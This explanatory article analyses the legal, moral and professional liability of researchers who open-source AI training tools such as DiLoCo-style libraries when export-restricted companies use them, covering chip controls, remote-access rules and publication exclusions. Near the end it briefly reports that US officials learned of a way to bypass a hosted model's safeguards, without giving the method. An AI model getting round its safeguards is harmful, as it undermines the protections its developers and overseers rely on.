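# Liability of researchers who open-source AI training tools used by restricted parties

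## The tools, the restricted parties and three kinds of responsibility

Researchers who build tools for training artificial intelligence (AI) models often publish them for anyone to use. Some of the companies that use these tools cannot lawfully buy the chips, rent the computing power or receive the help that a large training run needs, because governments, above all the United States, restrict access to these on grounds of national security and foreign policy. Liability for open-source training tools concerns what the publisher owes or risks when such a company uses the tools. The question is partly legal, partly moral and partly about the customs of people who write software together.

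A restricted party is a person, company or country that a law bars from receiving certain goods, services or help. A training run counts as restricted training when a rule forbids it or denies the trainer chips, computing services or help for it.

### The tools

The models behind today's chatbots are very large sets of numbers called parameters. In each training step, software runs a batch of text through the model, calculates how each parameter should change for the model to predict that text better (together, these changes make up the gradient), and adjusts the parameters slightly. Training repeats this for many thousands of steps. A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so developers split the work across hundreds or thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results.

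A training framework is software that runs the training of a model across many chips. Much of the field builds on PyTorch, a general library for neural networks, and adds more specialised frameworks on top. One of these is Megatron-LM, from the chipmaker Nvidia. The paper that introduced it, *Megatron-LM* (2019), distinguished data parallelism, in which every chip holds the whole model and processes a share of the text, from model parallelism, in which each chip holds only a piece of the model. The framework implemented model parallelism with a few targeted changes to existing PyTorch code. Later extensions made it possible to train models of more than 530 billion parameters, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

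Microsoft's DeepSpeed reduces the memory wasted in data parallelism, where every chip stores the same parameters, gradients and optimizer states (the running record that the training procedure keeps for each parameter). ZeRO, the method behind DeepSpeed, splits this data across the chips. A team that downloads one of these frameworks does not have to write and debug this kind of code itself.

Ordinary training has a drawback that no framework removes. At every step the chips must pool their gradients before any of them can go on, so they need very fast cables between them, and in practice they stand in the same place. Low-communication training lets distant groups of chips train one model while exchanging little data. The main family of such methods started at Google DeepMind, where Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, gave each group of chips its own copy of the model and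 its own share of the text. Each group trains alone for several hundred steps. Then the groups compare how far their copies have moved from the common starting point, and the average of those movements,

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(\theta-\theta_i),$$

determines one update to a shared copy. Here $\theta$ is the starting point, $\theta_i$ is the copy that group $i$ has after training alone, and $k$ is the number of groups. Every group takes the updated copy and begins again.

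With eight groups, 500 steps between exchanges and a small 150-million-parameter model, this took 500 times less communication than ordinary synchronised training. It also did slightly better on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text (15.02 against 15.30). By April 2026 the method had been used on a larger model. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) described a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can roughly supply. That is still small beside 530 billion parameters, but the groups can use different types of chip, which clearly appeals to anyone who cannot put enough identical chips in one building.

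An efficiency technique gets the same training result from less computing, memory or money. FlashAttention is a good example because it changes nothing about the model. Language models contain a step, attention, that compares every word in a passage with every other, so the table of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length. Standard code writes the whole table to the chip's large, slow memory and reads it back, which on typical hardware takes longer than the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (2022) introduced a version that processes the table in tiles small enough for the fast memory on the chip itself and gets exactly the same answer. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that it runs two to three times as fast as standard PyTorch attention. The original code was written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming language for its own chips, so anyone who wants to use it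 on another maker's chips has to adapt it.

### What open-sourcing consists of

To open-source a tool, its author licenses it for anyone to use and puts the code in a public repository (a site such as GitHub that stores the code with its history of changes), where anyone can download it. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, trace the idea to the free software movement of the 1980s, which held that everyone should be free to run, study, modify and share code. Since 1998 the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, has maintained a definition of open source and approved licences that meet it. Paris and colleagues point out that the definition fits AI models badly, because a model consists largely of trained parameters produced from code and data. The definition does fit training tools, which are ordinary source code. Anyone who has the code has the tool, but they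 also need chips, data and money to train a capable model.

Users who fix or extend the code can also send their changes back as patches, and the maintainers, who look after the project, decide whether to merge them into the official version.

Researchers cannot recall a tool once they have released it. They can delete the repository, but other people's copies remain, usually with permission to keep using them. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence, for example, grants copyright permission that is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". Released code also ends up inside other tools. *Understanding LLMs* (2024) notes that Nvidia's Megatron-LM now includes FlashAttention, so deleting the original repository would not remove the code from Megatron-LM.

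A published method is even harder to withdraw, because it does not depend on anyone's code. Google DeepMind described DiLoCo in November 2023, and by July 2024 *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) had rebuilt it as an open-source framework and used it to train a model on machines in three countries at once. The rebuilt version performed slightly worse, drawing level with the stronger baseline only at the end of the run, at 88,000 steps, whereas in the original experiments DiLoCo was already catching up at around 64,000. Still, it worked, and Google could not have prevented it. An author's control over who benefits from a tool is limited to what she decides before the release and what she does for particular users afterwards.

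### Restricted parties and the two American lists

Two US agencies matter most here. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports of goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, administers economic sanctions. Each agency keeps its own list of restricted parties, and people often confuse the two lists.

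BIS's Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes and individuals to whom nobody may send specified items without a licence. The requirement differs from entry to entry, and a listing is not a general ban on contact. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, say that a US company can deal with a listed entity, but warn that every such transaction is a red flag. In January 2025 BIS listed the AI developer Zhipu and nine related companies, saying that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. The notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, applies the strictest common terms, requiring a licence for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption that BIS will refuse it.

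A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds parties to the list by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. Politics can also affect listings. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June 2026 an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, but the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A Chinese AI company is therefore not necessarily on the list. Companies based elsewhere can also be listed, as when BIS added Singapore-based Megaspeed in November 2026.

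OFAC's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List covers people and companies that belong to or act for targeted countries, along with terrorists and drug traffickers. The United States blocks their assets, and according to OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, US persons generally may not deal with them. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many open-source projects, warns developers that these restrictions apply in open-source communities. It adds that a company on the Entity List falls under OFAC's rules only if OFAC has listed it too.

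The lists also treat subsidiaries differently. OFAC's sanctions automatically cover any company at least half owned by listed parties, even if the company itself is not listed. An Entity List entry does not by itself cover a separately incorporated subsidiary. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending its controls to certain affiliates, but it later suspended the rule. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027.

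Some restrictions depend on a party's location rather than its name. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the EAR's Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company headquartered in one of these countries can therefore be a restricted party for some purposes without being on any list.

### Legal liability, moral responsibility and professional norms

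Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or compensation claim that an agency or court can enforce. A person may be liable for their own breach of a rule, or may have secondary liability for a wrong that someone else commits.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame for an outcome or owes something to those it harms. It depends partly on what the person knew, what they could have foreseen and how much difference they made, and it doesn't require an official ruling.

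Professional norms are what colleagues expect of one another. Anyone who breaks them risks losing reputation and cooperation but does not face a fine. In AI, the norm has long favoured release, though Paris and colleagues also cite researchers who want more caution before openly publishing models with a serious risk of misuse.

Someone can be legally liable without being at fault morally or by the norms of open source, as an invented case shows. A volunteer in Ohio maintains a small open-source library. A stranger sends a fix, and the volunteer merges it and spends a few weeks answering his questions. The stranger works for a trading firm that is on no list, but a person on the SDN List owns 60 per cent of it, and nothing in the exchange hints at this. The volunteer has behaved well by the norms of open source, and it is hard to find any moral fault. But OFAC's sanctions cover the firm because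 of its owner, and many of them apply whether or not the software is public. They are also rules of strict liability, meaning that ignorance is no defence, so the volunteer could face a civil penalty.

If the administration had gone ahead and listed DeepSeek in June 2026, the legal position of anyone helping the company would have changed immediately, but the moral reasons for and against helping it would have stayed much the same. They would have changed only to the extent that obeying the law is itself a moral reason.

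### Five acts by one researcher

Much depends on exactly what the publisher does, so the following hypothetical changes only the publisher's actions. A researcher in the United States has written a library for low-communication training. A Chinese company designs its own AI chips and trains its own models. It is on the Entity List, on the same terms as Zhipu, but not on the SDN List. The researcher takes five steps, each involving her more closely with the company.

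1. Publishing to all. She puts the library in a public repository under an open-source licence, with instructions and example settings. The company's staff download it, as do a great many other people. She has no contact with any of them and does not know who they are.

2. Merging a restricted party's patch. An engineer at the company, writing from his work address, sends her a patch she did not ask for. It makes the library run on the company's chips. Chipmakers have an ordinary interest in this sort of thing, and AMD, for one, has published a walkthrough for running DiLoCo on its own chips with an open framework. She checks the code, finds it sound and merges it. From then on the official version works on those chips, and the company no longer has to redo the change with every new release.

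3. Helping its engineer. He starts to file bug reports. Training stalls when one site loses its connection, say, and she reads his logs, asks for more of them, suggests settings and corrects the code. Some of the corrections help every user. Some of the advice is of use only to him.

4. Tuning for it under contract. The company pays her to fit the library to its own data centres. She has to choose, among other things, how long each site should train alone, and there is a real trade-off in that. When Douillard and colleagues had the groups exchange results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, communication fell twentyfold and perplexity got 2.9 per cent worse. The settings she arrives at go to the company and to nobody else.

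5. Running a server for its training run. In the version of the method that Google's team set out in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central synchronizer collects pieces of the model from each site, merges them once enough sites have reported, and sends the result back. She operates that machine for the company. The shared copy of its model sits on her server for as long as the run lasts, the sites cannot combine their work without it, and she can switch it off.

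## What is restricted in AI training

US export rules restrict what a company needs to train an AI model: advanced chips, rented computing power and, in some circumstances, help from Americans. No US export rule forbids the training itself. The Chinese company in the hypothetical could run the researcher's library in its own building, on its own data and lawfully acquired chips, and the run itself would break no US rule.

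The publisher of a training tool can be secondarily liable only if someone else commits a legal wrong, and training a model is usually not one. If there is a violation, it lies in how the user obtained chips or computing power, or in the help that someone gave the user.

### Chips

The United States began to control advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised the controls a year later in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, for years a standard chip for training large models, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

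An exporter of such chips has to find out who owns the buyer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) that since November 2023 advanced chips have needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a Group D:5 country or Macau. This applies wherever the chips are delivered, so a sale to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore needs a licence just as a sale to the parent would.

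Exports that require a licence can still be approved. Since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed licence applications case by case when the chips going to China are below 21,000 TPP, such as Nvidia's H200. A Chinese company may therefore hold powerful American chips lawfully, so a developer who learns that one of her users trains on them has not necessarily learned of a violation.

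Using certain Chinese AI chips, including particular Huawei Ascend models, also risks violating US export controls, according to an alert BIS issued to industry on 13 May 2025. Penalties can include imprisonment. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported the alert in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS is concerned that the makers probably relied on US technology without the necessary licences. Because the restriction applies to the chip, it could matter to the researcher who merges the patch that makes her library run on the company's hardware. Reading and merging code doesn't use a chip, but if the engineer gave her a login to test the patch on the company's machines, she might be using one that the alert covers.

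### Help with training: the statement of May 2025

On the same day BIS published its fullest account of how the export rules apply to training, the *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025). It is not a new regulation. BIS was explaining how it reads its existing "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled goods and activities because of what they are for. It listed three activities that may need a licence:

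- sending advanced chips to anyone, cloud companies included, while knowing that the recipient will use them to train AI models for a party with its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau;
- transferring chips that are already abroad to a new user or a new use, while knowing that they will serve such training;
- for a US person, giving any support, or performing any contract, service or employment, while knowing that it will be used for such training or may assist it.

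The listed activities may trigger a licence requirement when there is knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This condition appears in the sentence that introduces the list and applies to every item, including the one on US persons. A US person must therefore know both that she is assisting training for a D:5 party and that the resulting model will have one of these uses. Without the condition, the item on US persons would seem to cover almost any dealings between an American developer and a Chinese AI company.

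For example, an American consultant might speed up training for a Beijing retailer's shopping assistant. She knows who her client is and that her work assists its training, but she knows of no weapons or intelligence work, so under the statement's wording the catch-all controls do not require a licence. They would require one if she did the same work for an institute that she knew was building a model for a military intelligence service.

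The BIS statement does not seem to give everyone who assists Chinese training the knowledge that the condition requires. In it, BIS announced its determination that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" these uses in D:5 countries, which could be read as putting everyone on notice. But knowing that some models could serve military intelligence is different from knowing that a particular model will, and if the general knowledge were enough, the condition would be redundant. The condition is still not a safe harbour, because BIS reminded exporters in the same document that they may not "self-blind" to avoid a licence requirement, and it pointed them to its lists of red flags.

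In the hypothetical, the researcher who only publishes her library knows of no particular training run. When she tunes it under contract or runs the server, she knows she is helping train a model for a Chinese company, and only the model's purpose remains to be established. If BIS had put the company on the Entity List for the reason it gave for Zhipu, advancing China's military modernisation, she would have a strong hint about that purpose, though military modernisation is a much broader category than military intelligence. Whether bug fixes and advice count as "support" at all depends on a definition elsewhere in the EAR.

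In a footnote to the statement, BIS also defined training as a process that involves feeding large quantities of data into a model while optimisation algorithms evaluate its outputs and improve its performance. The definition sets no minimum size beyond "large quantities", so even the small model in the first DiLoCo experiments would arguably count, as would further training of a finished model on a big new dataset. Running a finished model for its users would not count. Writing a training framework or inventing an efficiency technique would not count either, because neither involves feeding data into a model. A researcher who does either comes within the statement only through the words "may assist", and only if she has both kinds of knowledge.

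For developers outside the United States, the risk is being added to the Entity List. A European co-maintainer of the library is generally not a US person, so the item on support does not apply to him. But BIS warned that it may list foreign parties for acting against US national security and foreign policy interests, even if they have not violated the EAR. Its example was training models that could support weapons or military-intelligence uses for D:5 companies. A foreign firm that operated the server could plausibly fit that description. A foreign volunteer who merged a patch would be a very odd target, but BIS would not need to prove a violation to list him.

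### Rented computing power

For years a company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014 (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

The reasoning depends on what BIS has long counted as an export, which includes shipping hardware out of the country, transferring code abroad and making software available for download there. When a customer logs in to a remote machine, the chips stay where they are and he receives only the results, provided that he cannot download the software and gets no code, licence key or controlled technology.

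BIS treats putting a library online for the world to download as an export, although the EAR exempt most published code. It did not treat running the same library on one's own server for a foreign customer as an export. So, of the five acts, the one that involves the researcher least with the company looked more like an export than the one that involves her most. Anyone who wanted to restrict the server had to rely on the rules about help.

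A BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closed much of the gap for chips when it took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the aim was to align the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipment, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work. Both documents call ordinary AI chips "super intelligence" or "SI" chips because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use.

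BIS attached the new requirement to the movement of the chips and did not declare that renting out a computer is an export. Under a new section of the EAR, § 744.24, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are destined for a data centre that will give a D:5 or Macau company access to a significant volume of computing power. Indirect access counts, as does access for a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS will review applications case by case.

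The restrictions can also apply to chips already abroad if their use changes. If a data centre in Norway, for example, bought its chips for local customers and later starts to serve a Chinese AI company on a large scale, that change counts as a transfer and the operator needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this is true whether or not the operator took part in the original export. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the licence requirement, because the new section does not allow the usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of US content, which can otherwise fall outside the EAR.

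Data centres that were already selling significant computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This sanction is unusual because it would restrict the operator's future chip shipments and, on its face, would not fine it for services already supplied. If the 2009 and 2014 opinions were sound, those services were lawful when they began. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments significant but contestable. According to Greenberg Traurig, as late as May 2026 BIS had told genuine data centre operators that, until further notice, they need not stop using the advanced chips they already had.

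Commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt from the licence requirement. A Chinese retailer can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to decide which shoes to show its customers, but needs a licence to use them for a chatbot.

The new section differs from the May 2025 statement in two ways. First, it depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power is involved, and no longer on what the exporter knows about weapons or military intelligence. Second, it covers running models as well as training them. BIS explained that it wanted to control computing power on a scale suited to "training or running" advanced models, so the section applies even to a company that rents the chips only to serve a finished model.

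The rule changes less for the researcher than its scope suggests. According to BIS, the new duties fall on chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres, which must investigate their customers and apply for licences where necessary. A person who writes, fixes or tunes training software does not fall into any of these groups. If she helps the company with a training run, she still has to consider the catch-all controls on US persons, along with the Entity List if she sends the company anything.

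The rule also formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. That rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different tiers of countries. It would also have required licences to export the weights (trained parameters) of certain models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), this control applied to closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that took more than $10^{26}$ computational operations to train. This was the closest US export controls came to limiting the size of a training run, though it would have restricted only the export of the finished model and not the training itself.

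BIS announced in May 2025, two days before the rule was due to take effect, that it would not enforce it, but left it on the books. Greenberg Traurig reports that this caused so much confusion in the industry that BIS had to clarify a year later that the older requirement based on headquarters had never lapsed. The November rule clears this up. It keeps a few pieces of the unenforced rule, including the worldwide reach of the provision that brings certain foreign-made chips under US control. It also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips going to companies with a US parent are exempt from this licence requirement if the sender files reports.

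### When separate sites add up

A volume of computing power is "significant" under § 744.24 when it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. Roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, reach that threshold.

That is not many chips by the standards of large-scale training. Dividing the threshold by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations a second, or $7.5\times10^{17}$. At that speed the $10^{26}$ operations in the old AI Diffusion Rule would take

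$$\frac{10^{26}}{7.5\times10^{17}}\approx1.3\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

which is more than four years, and real training runs fall well short of a chip's theoretical peak. Ninety days just below the threshold would yield at most about $6\times10^{24}$ operations. BIS has drawn the line far below the largest training runs, so a company that wants to approach them with rented chips has to cross it or find some way of adding up smaller pieces.

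Low-communication training can combine computing power from several smaller sites. Suppose the Chinese company rents 300 H100s at each of three data centres, in Japan, Norway and Spain, and uses the researcher's library to train one model across them. Each site supplies about 4.7 million TPP. Two sites together supply 9.5 million, which is below the threshold, but all three supply 14.2 million, which is above it.

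The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that a network joins into one system, so that they pool their resources, share work and hold copies of the same data. A digital link can be enough, so the sites do not need a cable of their own. The library fits part of this description, because each site receives the same updated copy of the model after every exchange, which is fairly plainly replication, and the three sites work on one product. The purpose of the rule also suggests that the sites are linked, since 900 chips training one model are about as useful to the company in three buildings as in one.

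Other features of the method fit the description badly. The sites work for long stretches without contact. In the basic version of DiLoCo, no site takes over another's work, so it is hard to see any balancing of workloads. The description seems to suit a cloud company that routinely runs several buildings as one system better than a customer who joins up three rented halls for a month. Morrison Foerster likewise addresses its advice to operators with several sites, who it says should consider whether BIS may count those sites together.

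Section 744.24 is harder to apply if the three data centres belong to different companies, because it depends on what the exporter or operator knows. No company then provides more than 4.7 million TPP, and each may be unaware of the others. Low-communication methods also reduce the heavy traffic between sites that might reveal the arrangement.

So the rule leaves open whether training software can turn separate sites into linked ones. BIS would probably treat three sites run by one operator as linked if the operator knew they were training a single model, but would probably have trouble applying the rule to three unconnected landlords. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how sites count together toward it as key issues for the industry to raise in public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

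Even if the sites are linked, the licence requirement falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips, and the library's author does neither. Her five acts differ in how much she can see. When she publishes the library, she doesn't know that the three sites exist. When she operates the server that merges their work, she knows how many sites there are and when each one reports. She may well know how many chips each site has, which is more than any of the landlords knows. That would not make her an exporter, but she could hardly claim afterwards that she had not understood what she was helping to build.

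### Bans on training itself

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It has not become law.

A ban of this kind would affect researchers who publish training tools more than any further tightening of the chip rules would. Under the present rules, a stranger who downloads the library and trains on lawfully obtained chips commits no violation, so the researcher cannot be an accessory to one. Under a ban, the training run could itself be an offence, and the ordinary law on assisting offences would apply to anyone who knowingly helped with it.

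A ban's wording would determine whether it also covers publication. A ban on training applies to whoever runs the training, but a ban on developing advanced AI could be broader, because a new efficiency technique is arguably a step in development even if its inventor never trains a large model. The researcher might then breach the ban by publishing the technique, even if no one used it.

A US statute would also do little to restrict the Chinese company, whose training run in China would remain lawful there unless China adopted a similar ban, by treaty or on its own. An American researcher could then face a penalty at home for contributing to a training run that was legal where it took place.

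## When published code falls outside export control

If the researcher's library is subject to the EAR, she needs a licence before she can send it to the listed Chinese company, and BIS will presume against granting one. But § 734.3 excludes published software from the EAR. Whether the EAR covers her first act, releasing the library to everyone, therefore depends on what counts as published.

Most goods and software subject to the EAR need no licence for most destinations. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, items that are subject to the EAR but not on BIS's list of specially controlled items are classified as EAR99. A general training library would probably be EAR99. A researcher could send an unpublished version to a university in Canada without a licence, but not to a company whose Entity List entry covers EAR99 items.

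### What counts as published

The definition is in *§ 734.7 Published*, which the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, reproduces in full. Unclassified software or technology counts as published once the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". There are two conditions: the public must be able to get the material, and those who get it must be free to pass it on. Five examples follow, introduced by "such as", so other routes may also qualify:

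- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to obtain or buy the material;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, meeting or trade show that the interested public can generally attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a publicly available website;
- submission of a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or other representation of knowledge, if the author intends it to become public on acceptance.

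Submitted material is not yet public, so the regulation limits who may receive it to co-authors, editors and reviewers, researchers conducting fundamental research, and organisers of open conferences or gatherings. Co-authors and reviewers may be foreign, so an American can send a draft to a reviewer in Beijing without an export licence, even if the draft is later rejected.

The researcher's public repository meets both conditions. Anyone can download the library, and its open-source licence lets them redistribute it. This remains true even if a listed company uses the library and she could have guessed it would. Once the library is published, she could even email the company a copy, because the software is outside the EAR however it is sent. The same is true of the engineer's patch once she has merged it into the public version.

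Publication determines only whether the software is subject to the EAR. BIS says a person has no obligations under the EAR if neither their item nor their activity is subject to the regulations, and some kinds of help are regulated activities even when no controlled item changes hands. Whether publishing could itself be such help depends on how the EAR define support. Section 734.7 also does not bind OFAC, and sanctions law has its own, differently worded protection for "informational materials".

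### Research on its way to publication

A second exclusion covers work that has not yet been published or submitted. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (§ 734.8 of the EAR) excludes such technology or software from the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly within the field, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. BIS's undated *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that the research qualifies whether or not a journal accepts it.

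The exclusion depends on whether the researchers are free to publish. A sponsor may still check a draft for the sponsor's confidential information, and a university may briefly delay publication to protect a patent. If an employer can suppress a paper to keep a commercial lead, its researchers apparently do not meet this condition until the employer approves release. This matters in AI because companies do much of the work on training methods. Once anyone decides to keep the results proprietary, the software becomes subject to the EAR.

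The exclusion covers the results of research but not its inputs, so controlled software that someone supplies for a project stays controlled. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a guide for its research administrators, says that the exclusion also does not cover collaborations with listed parties. Section 734.8 contains no such exception, but the advice makes sense as a precaution because joint projects usually also involve equipment, services and unpublished inputs, to which other rules can apply.

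### Cases near the line

If the researcher lets anyone who enters an email address download her library, it is still available to the public. She could also charge for it, since § 734.7 counts subscriptions that anyone may buy. If she reviews each request and turns some people away, she has probably not published the library, because only the people she has chosen can get it. A site that is open to everyone except visitors from certain countries is harder to classify, and the regulation does not mention that case.

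A software licence that limits who may receive the code may bring it under export control. A clause against military use still lets everyone pass on copies, so it arguably restricts use but not dissemination. A clause forbidding users to give copies to anyone on the Entity List does restrict dissemination, so on a literal reading the library is unpublished and subject to the EAR. If a listed company's staff download it anyway, a controlled item has reached a listed party without an export licence. Civil liability for export violations is strict, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out in discussing users who trick AI models. It is hard to imagine BIS pursuing the library's author for a download she had forbidden, but legally she would be safer without the clause.

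She might also share the code privately before releasing it. Section 734.7 protects her if she sends it to a co-author or a conference reviewer. It does not if she sends it to the company's engineer a month early so that he can prepare a training run, because he is not a permitted recipient. She would then have to rely on § 734.8 and show that the code came from fundamental research and that she intended to publish it. A dated release plan would help show that intent. If she dropped the release and kept supplying only the company, she would need a licence from then on.

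Finally, she might publish a paper but keep the code private. The code then remains subject to export control, but the method described in the paper does not. Withholding the code may only inconvenience the company. Google DeepMind's paper on DiLoCo was enough for outsiders to build a working open-source version within eight months.

### Free for everyone, controlled for one

Oddly, the researcher may publish her library to the whole world, including the listed company, but needs a licence to give an unpublished version to that company alone. Under her contract she writes custom code for the company's data centres, and sending it requires a licence that BIS will presumably refuse. If she posted the same code in her public repository, the code would no longer need a licence, because § 734.7 applies regardless of her motive for publishing. The contract work might still expose her to liability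 as a form of help to the company.

Exempting published code seems less odd if export control is meant to protect a lead. Unlike a private transfer, a public release doesn't give one company an advantage over its rivals. But a company that is behind mostly wants to catch up, and a public tool helps it do that just as well as a private one.

A dispute over two hosted AI models in June 2026 showed the same asymmetry on a much larger scale. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the most capable models of the US developer Anthropic, ran on machines that Anthropic controlled. Customers sent prompts and received answers but never had the models themselves. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality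 in real time, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order extended to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

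The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular activity. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the letter had a sound basis. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, yet restricted all foreign nationals. The letter also depended on treating access as an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), but a Fable user never sees weights, architecture or source code. Commerce might reply that access amounts to a slow release, because users can train a rival model on a hosted model's answers (distillation). The essay answers that BIS does not treat the release of object code, the machine-readable form of a program,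 as a deemed export either, although engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed on 23 June also argued that access was not a release.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless presents the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a fair argument for controlling the model, but it does not show that answering a prompt exports the model.

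The Harvard essay also suggests that § 734.7 offered Anthropic a "plausible out", but this looks like the weaker defence. The exclusion for published material requires that people be able to download the model and pass it on. Hundreds of millions of people could use the service, but none of them could do that. Just Security similarly argues that a model's reply to one user is individual content for one recipient, so it does not become published merely because the public can use the model.

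If Anthropic had posted the weights for anyone to download, the exclusion would have applied on its face. Officials could then have done little about foreign users under the EAR, and nobody could have switched the model off. Because Anthropic had kept the model on its own machines, with safeguards and monitoring, the letter could still apply to the company.

On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). In a post quoted by Bove (2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic in the interim and that Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards. Withdrawing the letter ended the shutdown after 18 days but did not settle whether access to a hosted model is an export.

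### Arguments for and against the exclusion

Supporters of the exclusion mostly argue that controls on public information don't work. Just Security gives this as one of two reasons for the rule; the other is that controls would restrict legitimate research and public debate. Another Just Security article, on open-source models, predicts that attempts to keep public information from particular actors would leak and would disrupt innovation and American influence. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that controls on software and data have historically worked far less well than controls on physical goods. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, explains that few companies make advanced chips and moving them in bulk is hard to hide, while anyone can send a model file in seconds.

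The futility argument justifies ending control once a tool is public, but not letting the author publish it in the first place, when it may exist on only one laptop and a control could still keep it there. The freedom to publish has to be justified by the value of open research, by free speech, or by the likelihood that someone else will soon publish the same thing.

The Fable episode also supports a practical argument for the exclusion. Anthropic, with all its resources, could not sort its users by nationality, so a volunteer with a public repository has no chance of doing so. Without the exclusion, most open-source developers would have to choose between ignoring the law and not publishing. Under the present test, which they can apply without a lawyer, code is excluded if anyone can get it and its licence lets them share it.

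Critics reply that the exclusion undermines the rest of the policy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the United States built elaborate controls to slow Chinese AI and then left most open-source AI development outside them. Khawam observes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The objection is weaker for a training tool, which is useless without chips that remain controlled.

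Opponents of tighter rules point to foreign competition. A Just Security article from August 2026 argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China, and would lead universities, start-ups and governments to build on Chinese models. This argument applies only partly to training frameworks. Foreign alternatives would soon replace a general tool that was withheld, but an American author who withheld a new method might delay its use by some months.

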